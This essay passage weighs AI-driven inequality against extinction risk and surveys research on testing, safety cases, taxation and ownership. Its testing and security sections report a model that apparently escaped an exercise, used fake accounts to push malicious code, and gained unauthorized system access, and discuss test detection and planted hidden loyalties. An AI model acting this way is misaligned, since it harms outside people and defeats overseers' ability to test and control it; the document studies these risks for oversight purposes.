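A simple calculation shows how inequality can rival extinction, and how easily the result changes. Suppose the average income is 10 and life is worth living on any income above 0.1. A person's welfare is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their income to 0.1, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Extinction counts as zero welfare. In the unequal society, the richest tenth of people receive 90 percent of the income.

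| | Income | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with equal shares | 10 | 4.61 |
| Richest tenth, with unequal shares | 90 | 6.80 |
| Everyone else, with unequal shares | 1.11 | 2.41 |
| Average, with unequal shares | 10 | 2.85 |

Average welfare is about 38 percent lower in the unequal society, although total income is the same. Raising the equal society's chance of extinction from zero to about 38 percent would reduce its expected welfare by the same amount.

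That comparison assumes that inequality lasts for the whole of the future. If it lasts for only 1 percent of the future, such as the first century of 10,000 years, the loss falls to about 0.4 points. The chance that inequality becomes permanent therefore matters a great deal. A 20 percent chance of permanent inequality is as bad as a rise of nearly 8 points in the risk of extinction, and 20 times as bad as a century of inequality that is certain to end. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly treats high inequality as a harm that would matter much more if it became locked in.

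The comparison also depends on how long humanity is likely to survive. In Thorstad's simplest model, with a 20 percent extinction risk in every century, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of life in an equal society. Preventing inequality for this century alone is worth a similar amount, about 0.3 of a century. Preventing inequality that would otherwise last as long as humanity is worth about 1.5 centuries. But if the risk falls to 0.1 percent per century after two centuries, halving this century's risk is worth about 80 centuries, far more than preventing temporary inequality.

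The result also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists often describe this with a number, γ (gamma). When a person's income doubles, the value of an extra pound falls by half if γ is 1, which is the logarithmic case, and by three quarters if γ is 2. Changing only γ gives these losses from permanent inequality:

| γ | Loss of average welfare |
|---|---|
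| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.7% |

When γ is 0, an extra pound is worth as much to a millionaire as to a beggar, so the rich gain exactly what the poor lose. A higher γ means the rich get less from their extra income, but it does not always make inequality worse. When γ is 2, almost all of life's value comes from the first small amounts of income. The poor in the example have 11 times the income at which life becomes worth living, so they already have 92 percent of the welfare they would have with equal shares, whereas extinction would leave them with none.

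By contrast, a higher minimum increases the loss. If life were worth living only above an income of 1, the logarithmic loss would double to 76 percent, because most people would be barely above that income.

Growth can offset the loss. If AI made the unequal society ten times richer without changing anyone's share, average welfare would be 5.15, higher than in the original equal society. The poor would have slightly more than everyone had when shares were equal, but much less than if people had shared the new wealth. That second comparison is the relevant one for a government deciding how to distribute the wealth.

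### Fairness and individual claims

When people judge a society by its average welfare, one person's gain can cancel another's loss. Many moral theories reject this, but not all of them make inequality more important relative to extinction.

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, so they would add something to the 38 percent loss. But extinction would also end inequality, so egalitarians need another reason to oppose it, and most have one because they also care about welfare. Critics object that egalitarians must see some good in making the rich poorer even when it helps nobody.

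Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit when it goes to someone who is worse off, but they don't object to the gap itself. One way to apply this weighting is to take the square root of each person's welfare before averaging. In the logarithmic example, this reduces the loss due to inequality from 38 to 23 percent. The square root gives the most weight to the first units of welfare, which even the poor have and which extinction would destroy. So although prioritarianism strengthens the case for helping the poor rather than the rich, it can also strengthen the case for preventing extinction rather than inequality.

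Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. If an income of 1 is enough, everyone in the unequal society has enough, and the inequality does no harm. If people need 2, nine tenths of them fall short. Zvi Mowshowitz's willingness to let other people own galaxies is close to this view. How sufficientarians judge extinction depends on what they count. Those who want as many people as possible to have enough will see it as a disaster, but those who only want as few people as possible to fall short might not object if it were painless.

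Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the rules that a society lives by, and they compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up. Everyone alive has a strong complaint against a policy that risks killing them. People who never come to exist have none, so most of Bostrom's 10 million billion lives are left out of the comparison. In the example, a poor person can complain that equal shares would multiply their income by nine, while a rich person can reply that their own would be divided by nine. With logarithmic welfare, the gain and the loss are the same size, so the poor person's complaint must rest on being worse off, or on how the rich person came to own so much.

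Some people distinguish the two dangers by saying that extinction harms everyone, while inequality wrongs particular people. Harming someone means making them worse off, while wronging them means violating a claim they have on others. An asteroid can harm everyone without wronging anyone. A dictator who pays generous dividends may wrong citizens by taking away their vote, even if they end up richer. Claims like these can take priority over larger benefits. For example, an employer can't withhold wages on the grounds that the money would do more good in asteroid defence. Thorstad mentions a similar possible objection to longtermism, that duties to repair past wrongs might come before duties to improve the far future.

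The distinction is too simple for AI, however. A company that exposed eight billion people to a 1 percent risk of death for its own profit, without their consent, would wrong each of them. Inequality can also arise without wronging anyone, as in Gary Fields's example of equals who freely enter a fair lottery.

Views about future people can change the comparison more than any of these theories. Some philosophers think creating a happy person is not good in itself. On that view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would add little to the loss. Inequality that lasted for the lifetimes of people now alive would then cover most of the period that mattered, so the loss from it would be closer to 38 points than to 0.4. Poor people in later centuries might still count if they were going to exist anyway, so permanent inequality could matter more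 than extinction.

### Trading growth for a risk of extinction

Economists have studied a related choice between AI's benefits and its dangers. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until:

value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

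The value of a year of life is in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, who consumes about 40,000 dollars a year and whose year of life is worth around 250,000 dollars. The right-hand side is 10. As people get richer they have more to lose, so the value of a year of life rises until the two sides are equal. The stopping point depends on γ:

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
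|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all. These risk figures are invented. They show how sensitive the decision is to the level of risk, but they are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

In a second version, people face one immediate gamble. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7 percent risk of extinction, because consumption can add only so much to welfare. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30 percent, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

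Everyone in these calculations consumes the same amount. Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, because they have more to gain from higher consumption. In the logarithmic version, for someone with a ninth of average American consumption, like the poor in the worked example, a year of life is worth 3.8 years of their consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, this person would use the AI until their consumption had more than tripled, while the average American would not use it at all.

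That is true only if the poor person gets the full 10 percent growth. If their consumption grew by 5 percent a year, the right-hand side would be 2.5, and they would refuse too. If all the gains went to the owners of AI, the poor would be risking their lives for no benefit. The distribution of AI's benefits therefore affects both how good the result will be and how much danger is worth accepting.

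Using the same formula to judge inequality can produce absurd results. With γ at 2, Jones's figures imply that life is not worth living on less than about 5,700 dollars a year. Hundreds of millions of people live on much less, and there is no reason to think that most of them would be better off dead. The figures also imply that a society with average American consumption would be worse than extinction if a tenth of its people did nine tenths of the consuming. Jones chose the figures to match an average American, so they aren't a reliable guide to the lives of the very poor.

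In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In the main scenario, the risk is 1 percent over a decade, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. The best level of spending in that scenario is 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averages 8.1 percent, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

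These figures count only people alive today. Giving future people as much weight as one extra generation raises the main estimate to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on this analysis rather than the longtermist argument, which would demand extreme sacrifices from people today. A person can therefore reject Bostrom's astronomical numbers and still think governments neglect the risk of extinction.

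The spending model has a single typical person, so it can't show who should pay. That matters a great deal when spending is 8 percent of output, since a tax on wages would widen the gap between workers and owners, while a tax on capital could narrow it. Putting a price on life also raises a fairness problem. In Jones's logarithmic version, a year of life is worth about 240,000 dollars to the average American but about 17,000 dollars to someone who consumes a ninth as much, mainly because that person has less money to offer. An agency can avoid this by using one value for everyone in a country. But if each country used its own average, the same risk of death would still justify far less spending in a poor country than in a rich one.

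### Where the next researcher helps most

A problem can be larger than another and still be a worse use of one more person's time. Researchers who compare causes often consider three things: scale (how much value solving the whole problem would add), tractability (how much of it people would solve by increasing their effort) and neglectedness (how little effort it receives now). Here is an example with invented numbers:

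| | Value lost | Researchers now | Share solved by doubling researchers | Gain from one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Inequality | 20 | 50 | 5% | 0.02 |

The last column is roughly the value lost multiplied by the share solved, divided by the number of researchers. Catastrophe is five times as large a problem and twice as tractable, but an extra researcher achieves twice as much on inequality because so few people work on it. Once 100 people are working on inequality, an extra researcher achieves about the same on either problem.

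Forethought estimates that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two roughly cancel out, so taken literally, the figures make an extra person's time about 100 times as valuable when spent on flourishing. Forethought concludes only that flourishing's priority is at least in the same range as survival's. This caution is sensible because each figure is a rough guess, and tractability is the least certain.

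Inequality is less neglected than flourishing as a whole. Far more people care about wages and taxes than about how humanity will govern other solar systems, and many economists already study inequality. But even though the subject in general is not neglected, narrow questions within it can get little attention. Forethought makes this point about autocracy, which many people study, although very few work on preventing AI-enabled coups. The question of who will own the machines after full automation may be similarly neglected. Crowded areas of catastrophe research can also contain important questions that nobody is working on.

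Work on catastrophe may be more tractable than work on inequality. A company or foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment without anyone else's agreement. Changing who owns capital usually requires legislation, and the people who would lose from it have the money to resist. Work on inequality could also take years to influence policy, and advanced AI might already exist by then. But work on AI takeovers looked hopeless a decade ago, and became more tractable after researchers spent years on basic questions and founded organizations that could hire people.

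When a person is choosing what to work on, their own abilities matter more than averages across researchers. An economist who understands capital taxation might achieve 20 times as much on inequality as on the inner workings of language models. Inequality would then be the better choice for that economist, even if a typical researcher could do 10 times as much good by working to prevent a catastrophe.

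## What near-term research does each concern require?

Researchers who work on catastrophic risk mostly study AI models and the companies that build them, while those who work on inequality have to study the economy around the models, including who owns them, who works alongside them and how governments tax them. A safety team has to test a model before people rely on it, which may be only weeks away, and then start again with the next one. Economists may have more time, but they could also be late because new statistics and tax treaties take years to produce.

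### Testing what a model can do

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it pursued a harmful goal. Testers give the model tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or running an AI research project without help. If the model fails despite good tools and many attempts, it probably can't do much damage, whatever its goals. AI companies do much of this testing. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR, a non-profit in California, also run tests.

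Tests are becoming too easy to measure the limits of models' abilities. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended problem it chose poor measures of success. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also become too easy to be informative, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

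Harder tests are slow to make. If one expert has to try each task to check its difficulty, checking 50 month-long tasks alone takes more than four years of expert work. A model might solve the tasks soon after they are ready.

### Testing what a model will do

Alignment researchers try to make models behave as intended. One way they check whether they succeeded is to put a model in a situation where it could do something forbidden. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this partly by accident in an exercise described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.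 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could detect that they were being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary work, but good behaviour that depends on detecting a test is weak evidence of what the models would do elsewhere.

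Rare behaviour is hard to catch even when a model can't recognize a test. A behaviour that happens once in 10,000 runs has only a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in 43 runs. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

Researchers can also search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. It missed the fourth because it didn't realize that some other transcripts involved internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. Outsiders would need the company's logs to repeat the search.

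Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Their work could help settle the dispute over Mythos 5's successors. If they found an internal pattern that appeared whenever a model recognized that it was being tested, they could suppress the pattern and see whether the model behaved worse. Worse behavior would be strong evidence of a problem, but unchanged behavior would be weaker evidence of safety, because the model might also represent being tested in a way they had not found.

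### Security

Security researchers try to stop outsiders from stealing a model, insiders from tampering with it, and the model from reaching systems it should not use. They test defences by attacking them and study logs of past failures. They need to finish this work before training ends, because a company can't recall a stolen copy.

In the four cases Anthropic investigated, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Better alignment might have stopped the model when it reached real systems, but correctly configured computers would have stopped it whether or not it was aligned. Security that prevents a model from being stolen can also leave a few people with power over it, so a company that improves its security also needs checks on those who control access.

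### Safety cases and METR's review

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, based on eight claims. It claims, for example, that models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model were misaligned. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong. Models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, for instance, or their abilities might change suddenly as the models grow.

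In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

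A safety case that depends on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 50 percent chance that safeguards then fail, and a 4 percent chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.04 percent. If the next model is 80 percent likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises twentyfold to 0.8 percent. METR's 38 tasks were already too easy to show the limits of Mythos 5's capabilities.

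Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Better access would help with some, but not all, of the gaps they found. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training made a model safer or only taught it to score well. The most useful near-term work may therefore be to check these tests by giving auditors models with known faults and recording how often the auditors find them.

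### Aligned with whom?

An aligned AI system does what the people responsible for it intend, even if they care about nobody else.

Suppose two towns of 1,000 people each have the same perfectly aligned machines, which do exactly what their owners ask and produce goods worth $100 million a year. One family owns all the machines in the first town, while the residents of the second own equal shares. Everyone in the second town receives $100,000 a year, but the other residents of the first depend on wages, taxes or the family's generosity. Better alignment research would not change who owns the machines. It might strengthen the family's position, because reliable machines, unlike human workers, never strike, steal or refuse an order.

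Developers can make a model serve people besides its owner. A model that refuses to help with fraud already protects people who are not its customers. But a rule against fraud leaves profits with whoever owns the model, and somebody still has to write the rules. Equal ownership isn't enough either. If the machines in the second town pursued goals of their own, the residents would not control them, even though each owned an equal share.

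### Measuring who gains

In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI. Its nine "grand challenges" include income distribution, who holds decision-making power, relations between economies, and safety. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews the wider literature and warns that estimates of a job's exposure to AI describe what is technically possible and don't predict whether firms will adopt AI or whether anyone will lose a job. Ruan also wants researchers to measure what work provides besides pay, such as status, social contact and bargaining power.

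The most useful dataset would record how AI is used in each person's job, what they earn, what they own and what their parents owned. Danish researchers have linked the first two, but few countries could add the rest. Tax authorities often know about dividends but not about assets held in foreign trusts or stakes in private companies, which have no daily market price. National statistics offices could build the dataset with tax authorities and AI companies, provided they protected people's privacy.

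With such data, economists could test whether people's wealth increasingly depends on their parents' wealth. If parents' wealth made no difference, 10 percent of children from the richest tenth of families would end up in the richest tenth themselves. Suppose the figure is 30 percent for people who started work before AI spread and 60 percent for those who started later. That would be a sign of stratification, although researchers would still have to rule out other causes. They need to start collecting the data now, because it will be hard to reconstruct later who used AI at work in 2026 and what they owned.

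Another measurement would show how close the economy is to needing no workers. Albrecht points out that "robots building robots", a common description of this, could mean several things: machines might need fewer workers to run them, get around shortages of energy and materials, become cheaper to build and install, or become easier to move. Economists could measure each one separately.

Economists could count all the human hours that go into a new robot, from the mine to the assembly line. If robot production doubles and the hours double too, labour still limits growth, but if the hours barely change, machines are close to reproducing themselves. The economists would also need to check, at more than one factory, whether the robots earned the 33 percent a year that Albrecht thinks investors would require, and whether they still did as robots became more plentiful.

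### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive tax on capital to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for the tax.

Suppose savers insist on earning 5 percent a year after tax, and the government starts taking half of all returns. Machines must now earn 10 percent before tax, or people will spend their money instead of investing it. Investment falls until machines are scarce enough to earn 10 percent, so savers still get 5 percent after tax on whatever they keep invested. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, a capital share of 35 percent, and no depreciation, capital falls by about 66 percent, and output and wages fall by about 31 percent. The tax raises revenue equal to 12 percent of the economy's original output, but workers lose wages equal to 20 percent, so they would be worse off even if they received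 all the revenue.

A global agreement to tax capital would stop owners from moving it to another country, but they could still choose not to save. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the capital stock shrinks in response to a tax. He therefore thinks Trammell and Patel's forecast undermines their remedy.

The argument is strong for an economy that still needs workers, but it assumes that savers keep cutting back until their after-tax return fully recovers. That could take decades, and if some rich people kept saving at lower returns, owners would pay part of the tax. The argument fails once machines can do everything, because workers' pay no longer depends on how many machines they have to work with, and making machines scarcer doesn't raise the return on them. Owners therefore can't pass the tax on to workers.

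The cost would then be slower growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. Suppose machines earn 30 percent a year, owners reinvest half of what they keep, and the public spends all the tax revenue:

| Tax on returns | Yearly growth of capital | Revenue in year 20 | Revenue in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.4 | 17 |
| 50% | 7.5% | 0.6 | 6 |

Revenue is in multiples of the starting capital. The higher tax raises more money each year for about 30 years, and then the lower tax raises more. Someone who wants to help people alive during the transition might choose the higher rate, but it would leave later generations with a smaller economy.

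The same tax could therefore hurt workers while production depends on them and help them once it doesn't. Governments need to know how strongly rich savers respond to taxes and how close machines are to building one another. Economists can study the first question now by comparing what people save before and after tax changes.

Capital flight is a separate problem, and Trammell and Patel expect it to get worse. An investor might have equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, put all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100 percent, this would take less than a year. Robot factories could also go to places without skilled workers, or even to international waters.

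Governments can still punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland abandon its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A treaty on capital taxes would be much easier to enforce if governments agreed on it before then.

### Other things to tax

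Each alternative to a capital tax has a different drawback. For example, a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, and Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership partly to spread power.

Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid both slower growth and capital flight, since land can't be moved abroad. But resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so these taxes could redistribute at most that much. Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than taxes on living owners do, because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But if AI made the rich live much longer, governments would collect the tax less often.

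A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, since large data centres are hard to hide. But it would charge a hospital and an advertising company the same amount for the same computing, however different their profits. It would also collect less from each unit of AI work as chips and models became more efficient. A tax on sales of AI output would avoid that problem, but companies that used their own AI internally might have no such sales to tax.

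Whether a profit tax can compensate displaced workers also depends on timing. In Jackson and Kanik's model, when a single company sells AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI displaces. A tax on those profits can't make up for the lost wages, so the government also has to tax the people who build AI, whose pay is rising. Later, the profits grow enough for a tax on them to cover all of the workers' losses.

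The right tax rate also depends on the goal. In the version of the model where AI companies compete, keeping displaced workers as well off as before requires a tax on AI builders that rises and then falls, because the economy eventually grows faster than the cost of compensating those workers. Sharing the gains equally among all workers requires a tax that keeps rising. Jackson and Kanik assume that taxes on wages don't make people work less. That is doubtful for AI engineers, who can often move to another country.

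The companies have also made proposals. In a passage that Jackson and Kanik quote, OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments rely more on taxing capital, including "higher taxes on capital gains at the top". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that the solution would involve "taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies in particular. In October 2025 Anthropic listed ideas worth studying, including taxes on computing power or AI output and national funds that own stakes in AI.

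These proposals are more credible because they would cost the companies money, but the companies still have a stake in how governments design them. A growing company would owe no profit tax in a year without profits, but a tax on computing power would raise its costs immediately. Promising to share future wealth may also make the public more willing to let companies build the technology. Finance ministries and independent economists should therefore estimate the costs instead of relying on the companies' figures.

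### Sharing windfalls and ownership

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe, Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed it in 2020. The promise is cheapest to make before anyone knows which company will earn such profits. If a company has a 1 percent chance of one day owing $371 billion, its expected cost today is $3.7 billion.

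That figure comes from the following example. Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year, and a company promises to give away increasing shares of its profits:

| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share given away | Gift from a $3 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
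| Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |
| Total | | $370.8 billion |

Divided among 8.2 billion people, the gift comes to about $45 each. If it went only to the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, they would get about $460 each, which would raise the income of even the best-off among them by more than 40 percent. Inequality between countries therefore depends as much on who controls the money as on the size of the gift.

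The clause also has a large loophole. If five companies each made $600 billion, they would together give away only $24 billion, less than one company with the same total profit would. A single company could therefore try to give away less by splitting itself up. The windfall may also not go to AI developers. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of things that become more valuable alongside it. Railways, for instance, enriched people who traded the goods they carried more than they enriched railway owners. A clause signed only by AI companies would not cover the equivalent owners today. Lawyers would also need to find out whether courts could enforce the promise against a company powerful enough to ignore them.

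Public wealth funds avoid the problem of thresholds by owning shares from the start. Anthropic recently contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei counts among the company's costly decisions in a reply published in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A 5 percent stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 4 percent of that annually would give everyone on Earth about 24 cents a year.

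To pay everyone $1,000 a year at the same rate, a fund would need about $205 trillion, more than a year of world output. Such funds can't replace wages today, but they could if AI made their shares far more valuable. Economists need to work out how quickly a fund would have to buy shares to be able to support people when their wages disappeared.

A fund also gives someone control over the shares. Trammell and Patel observe that if income were all that mattered, the state could own everything, let AI managers compete, and send everyone an equal payment. That might even be more efficient, since large fortunes are cheaper to manage. But it would give enormous power to whoever ran the state. Giving people their own shares would spread that power, but poor people might sell theirs. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to restrict how quickly people can spend such assets, which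 would protect their descendants but would limit their own freedom.

Transfers between countries are harder than transfers within one, because voters in rich countries would have to support payments to people who can't vote there. Development economists could start with small trials of ways to pay people without bank accounts and stop local officials from taking the money. A fund owned jointly by many countries might last longer than yearly aid, since no single parliament could cancel it.

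### Keeping ordinary people's bargaining power

Whoever provides people's income can take it away, so researchers also need to know which institutions would keep power widely shared when nobody needs people's labour. Historians and political scientists can compare countries where workers lost economic importance, and lawyers can draft new rights.

Trammell and Patel compare the problem to physical fitness. Work used to keep people fit, and when it became less physical they gained weight. The solution was to exercise at the gym rather than return to farm work. Similarly, people could deliberately maintain political power once their work no longer gave it to them. Trammell and Patel suggest that this power might come from people's ability to cause damage instead of their ability to produce, though they hope the damage people could do would not be enough "to bring the world to its knees".

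Spreading control by giving people weapons would be dangerous. Someone who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* commented under the essay that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, not governments run by machines. Such governments would also have a reason to treat a large, free population as a security risk. Laws that spread control without giving anyone a weapon look much safer.

One measurable goal is to keep enough people involved in dangerous decisions. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 500 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The chance that nobody refuses is less than 1 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance rises to 95 percent. Real people influence one another, so the actual figures would differ. But researchers could count how many human approvals a military or police order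 requires and track whether the number is falling. They could then test substitute checks, such as requiring a judge and a legislative committee to approve orders to autonomous weapons.

As Laine argued, people have the best chance of securing such institutions while others still depend on their work.

### Detecting hidden loyalties

An AI system that secretly serves one person could help that person seize power, so detecting hidden loyalties would reduce the chances of both a coup and a permanent ruling class. The eighth claim in Anthropic's safety case is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic spends less than a page on that claim and about 12 pages on severe misalignment that arises by accident.

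Researchers can practise detecting secret goals by training a model to have one and asking other teams to find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025, though the goal was to exploit flaws in the model's training, not to serve a particular person. Three of the four teams found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, and an outside inspector who can only chat with a model would be in a similar position.

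Real hidden loyalties could be harder to find than those in the exercise. The person who planted one might also control the training records, and the model might act on it only after a particular phrase or in a real crisis. Researchers could make the exercise more realistic by letting the first team falsify records and choose a rare trigger. They could also reward auditors for avoiding false alarms. If one model in 1,000 has a hidden loyalty, and a test catches every such model but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, about ten of every eleven flagged models will not have one.

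### Transparency about internal use

In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model overall was an unreleased one it called Model 2. Regulators trying to prevent a catastrophe need to know what such models do inside a company, and economists studying inequality need the same information to measure how far ahead insiders are.

AI companies have started to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents used inside the companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*.

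Anthropic could still withhold confidential evidence. It redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what remained. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since speeding up individual work doesn't speed up a whole laboratory by the same amount.

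The speed of research affects every deadline in this field. If AI development that used to take ten years now takes five, governments have half as long to collect data and negotiate taxes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

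Companies could publish some useful facts without revealing how to train a model, such as when employees first got access to each model, how much computing power they used internally, and how many people could change the model's instructions. They could share the rest with a regulator in confidence. These disclosures would let economists compare employees' access with the public's and help safety researchers notice when an untested model was doing important work.

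### Whose instructions should AI refuse?

Human soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders, and AI systems that replace them will need rules for doing the same. A model might refuse to help anyone, including its developer's chief executive, build hidden loyalties into another model, rig an election or escape a court's authority. Lawyers and political scientists would have to define such cases, and safety researchers would have to test whether models recognize them.

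One test would give a model the same request, such as an order to disable a newspaper's website, from a stranger, a general, a president and the head of the company that built the model. If the model refused the stranger but obeyed the company's head, its refusals would protect the powerful from everyone else. Testers should also include lawful requests that owners might dislike, such as a tax authority's request for help finding hidden assets, because a model that refused those would protect inequality.

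It would sometimes be difficult to decide whether a model should refuse. During a disputed election, two people may both claim to be president, and a model that obeyed the wrong one could help a coup succeed. The rules for refusal would also give power to the people who wrote them, so it would be risky to let a single company write them.

Safety researchers want people to be able to correct or shut down an AI system that goes wrong, but a model trained to refuse its developer might resist this too. A narrower rule could reduce the conflict by having the model decline to take part in a power grab but never sabotage equipment, deceive people or prevent its own shutdown. A would-be dictator could then retrain the model to obey, so outside inspectors would also need to detect changes to its rules.

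The table compares the research programmes:

| Programme | Main question | Methods and data | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What harm could a model do? | Difficult tasks and expert comparisons | AI companies, AISI, METR | Before each model's first serious use |
| Alignment and interpretability | Will it behave well when nobody is testing it? | Audits, transcripts and study of its internal workings | AI companies, universities, evaluators | Before people rely on it |
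| Security | Can anyone steal or alter it, and can it escape? | Practice attacks and incident logs | Security engineers, governments | Before training ends |
| Safety cases | Does the evidence justify using it? | Structured arguments and outside review | AI companies, regulators, evaluators | Before use, then again for each model |
| Measurement | Who gains, and are ranks hardening? | Linked records of AI use, pay, wealth and family | Statistics offices, economists | Now, while a baseline is still possible |
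| Public finance | Who would really pay each tax? | Tax records, economic models and past reforms | Finance ministries, economists | Before capital can easily move away |
| Ownership and sharing | How can people everywhere own part of the gains? | Contracts, fund design and payment trials | Lawyers, development economists | Before anyone knows who will win |
| Bargaining power | What protects people whom nobody needs to employ? | History, law and counts of human approvals | Political scientists, lawyers, unions | While strikes still work |
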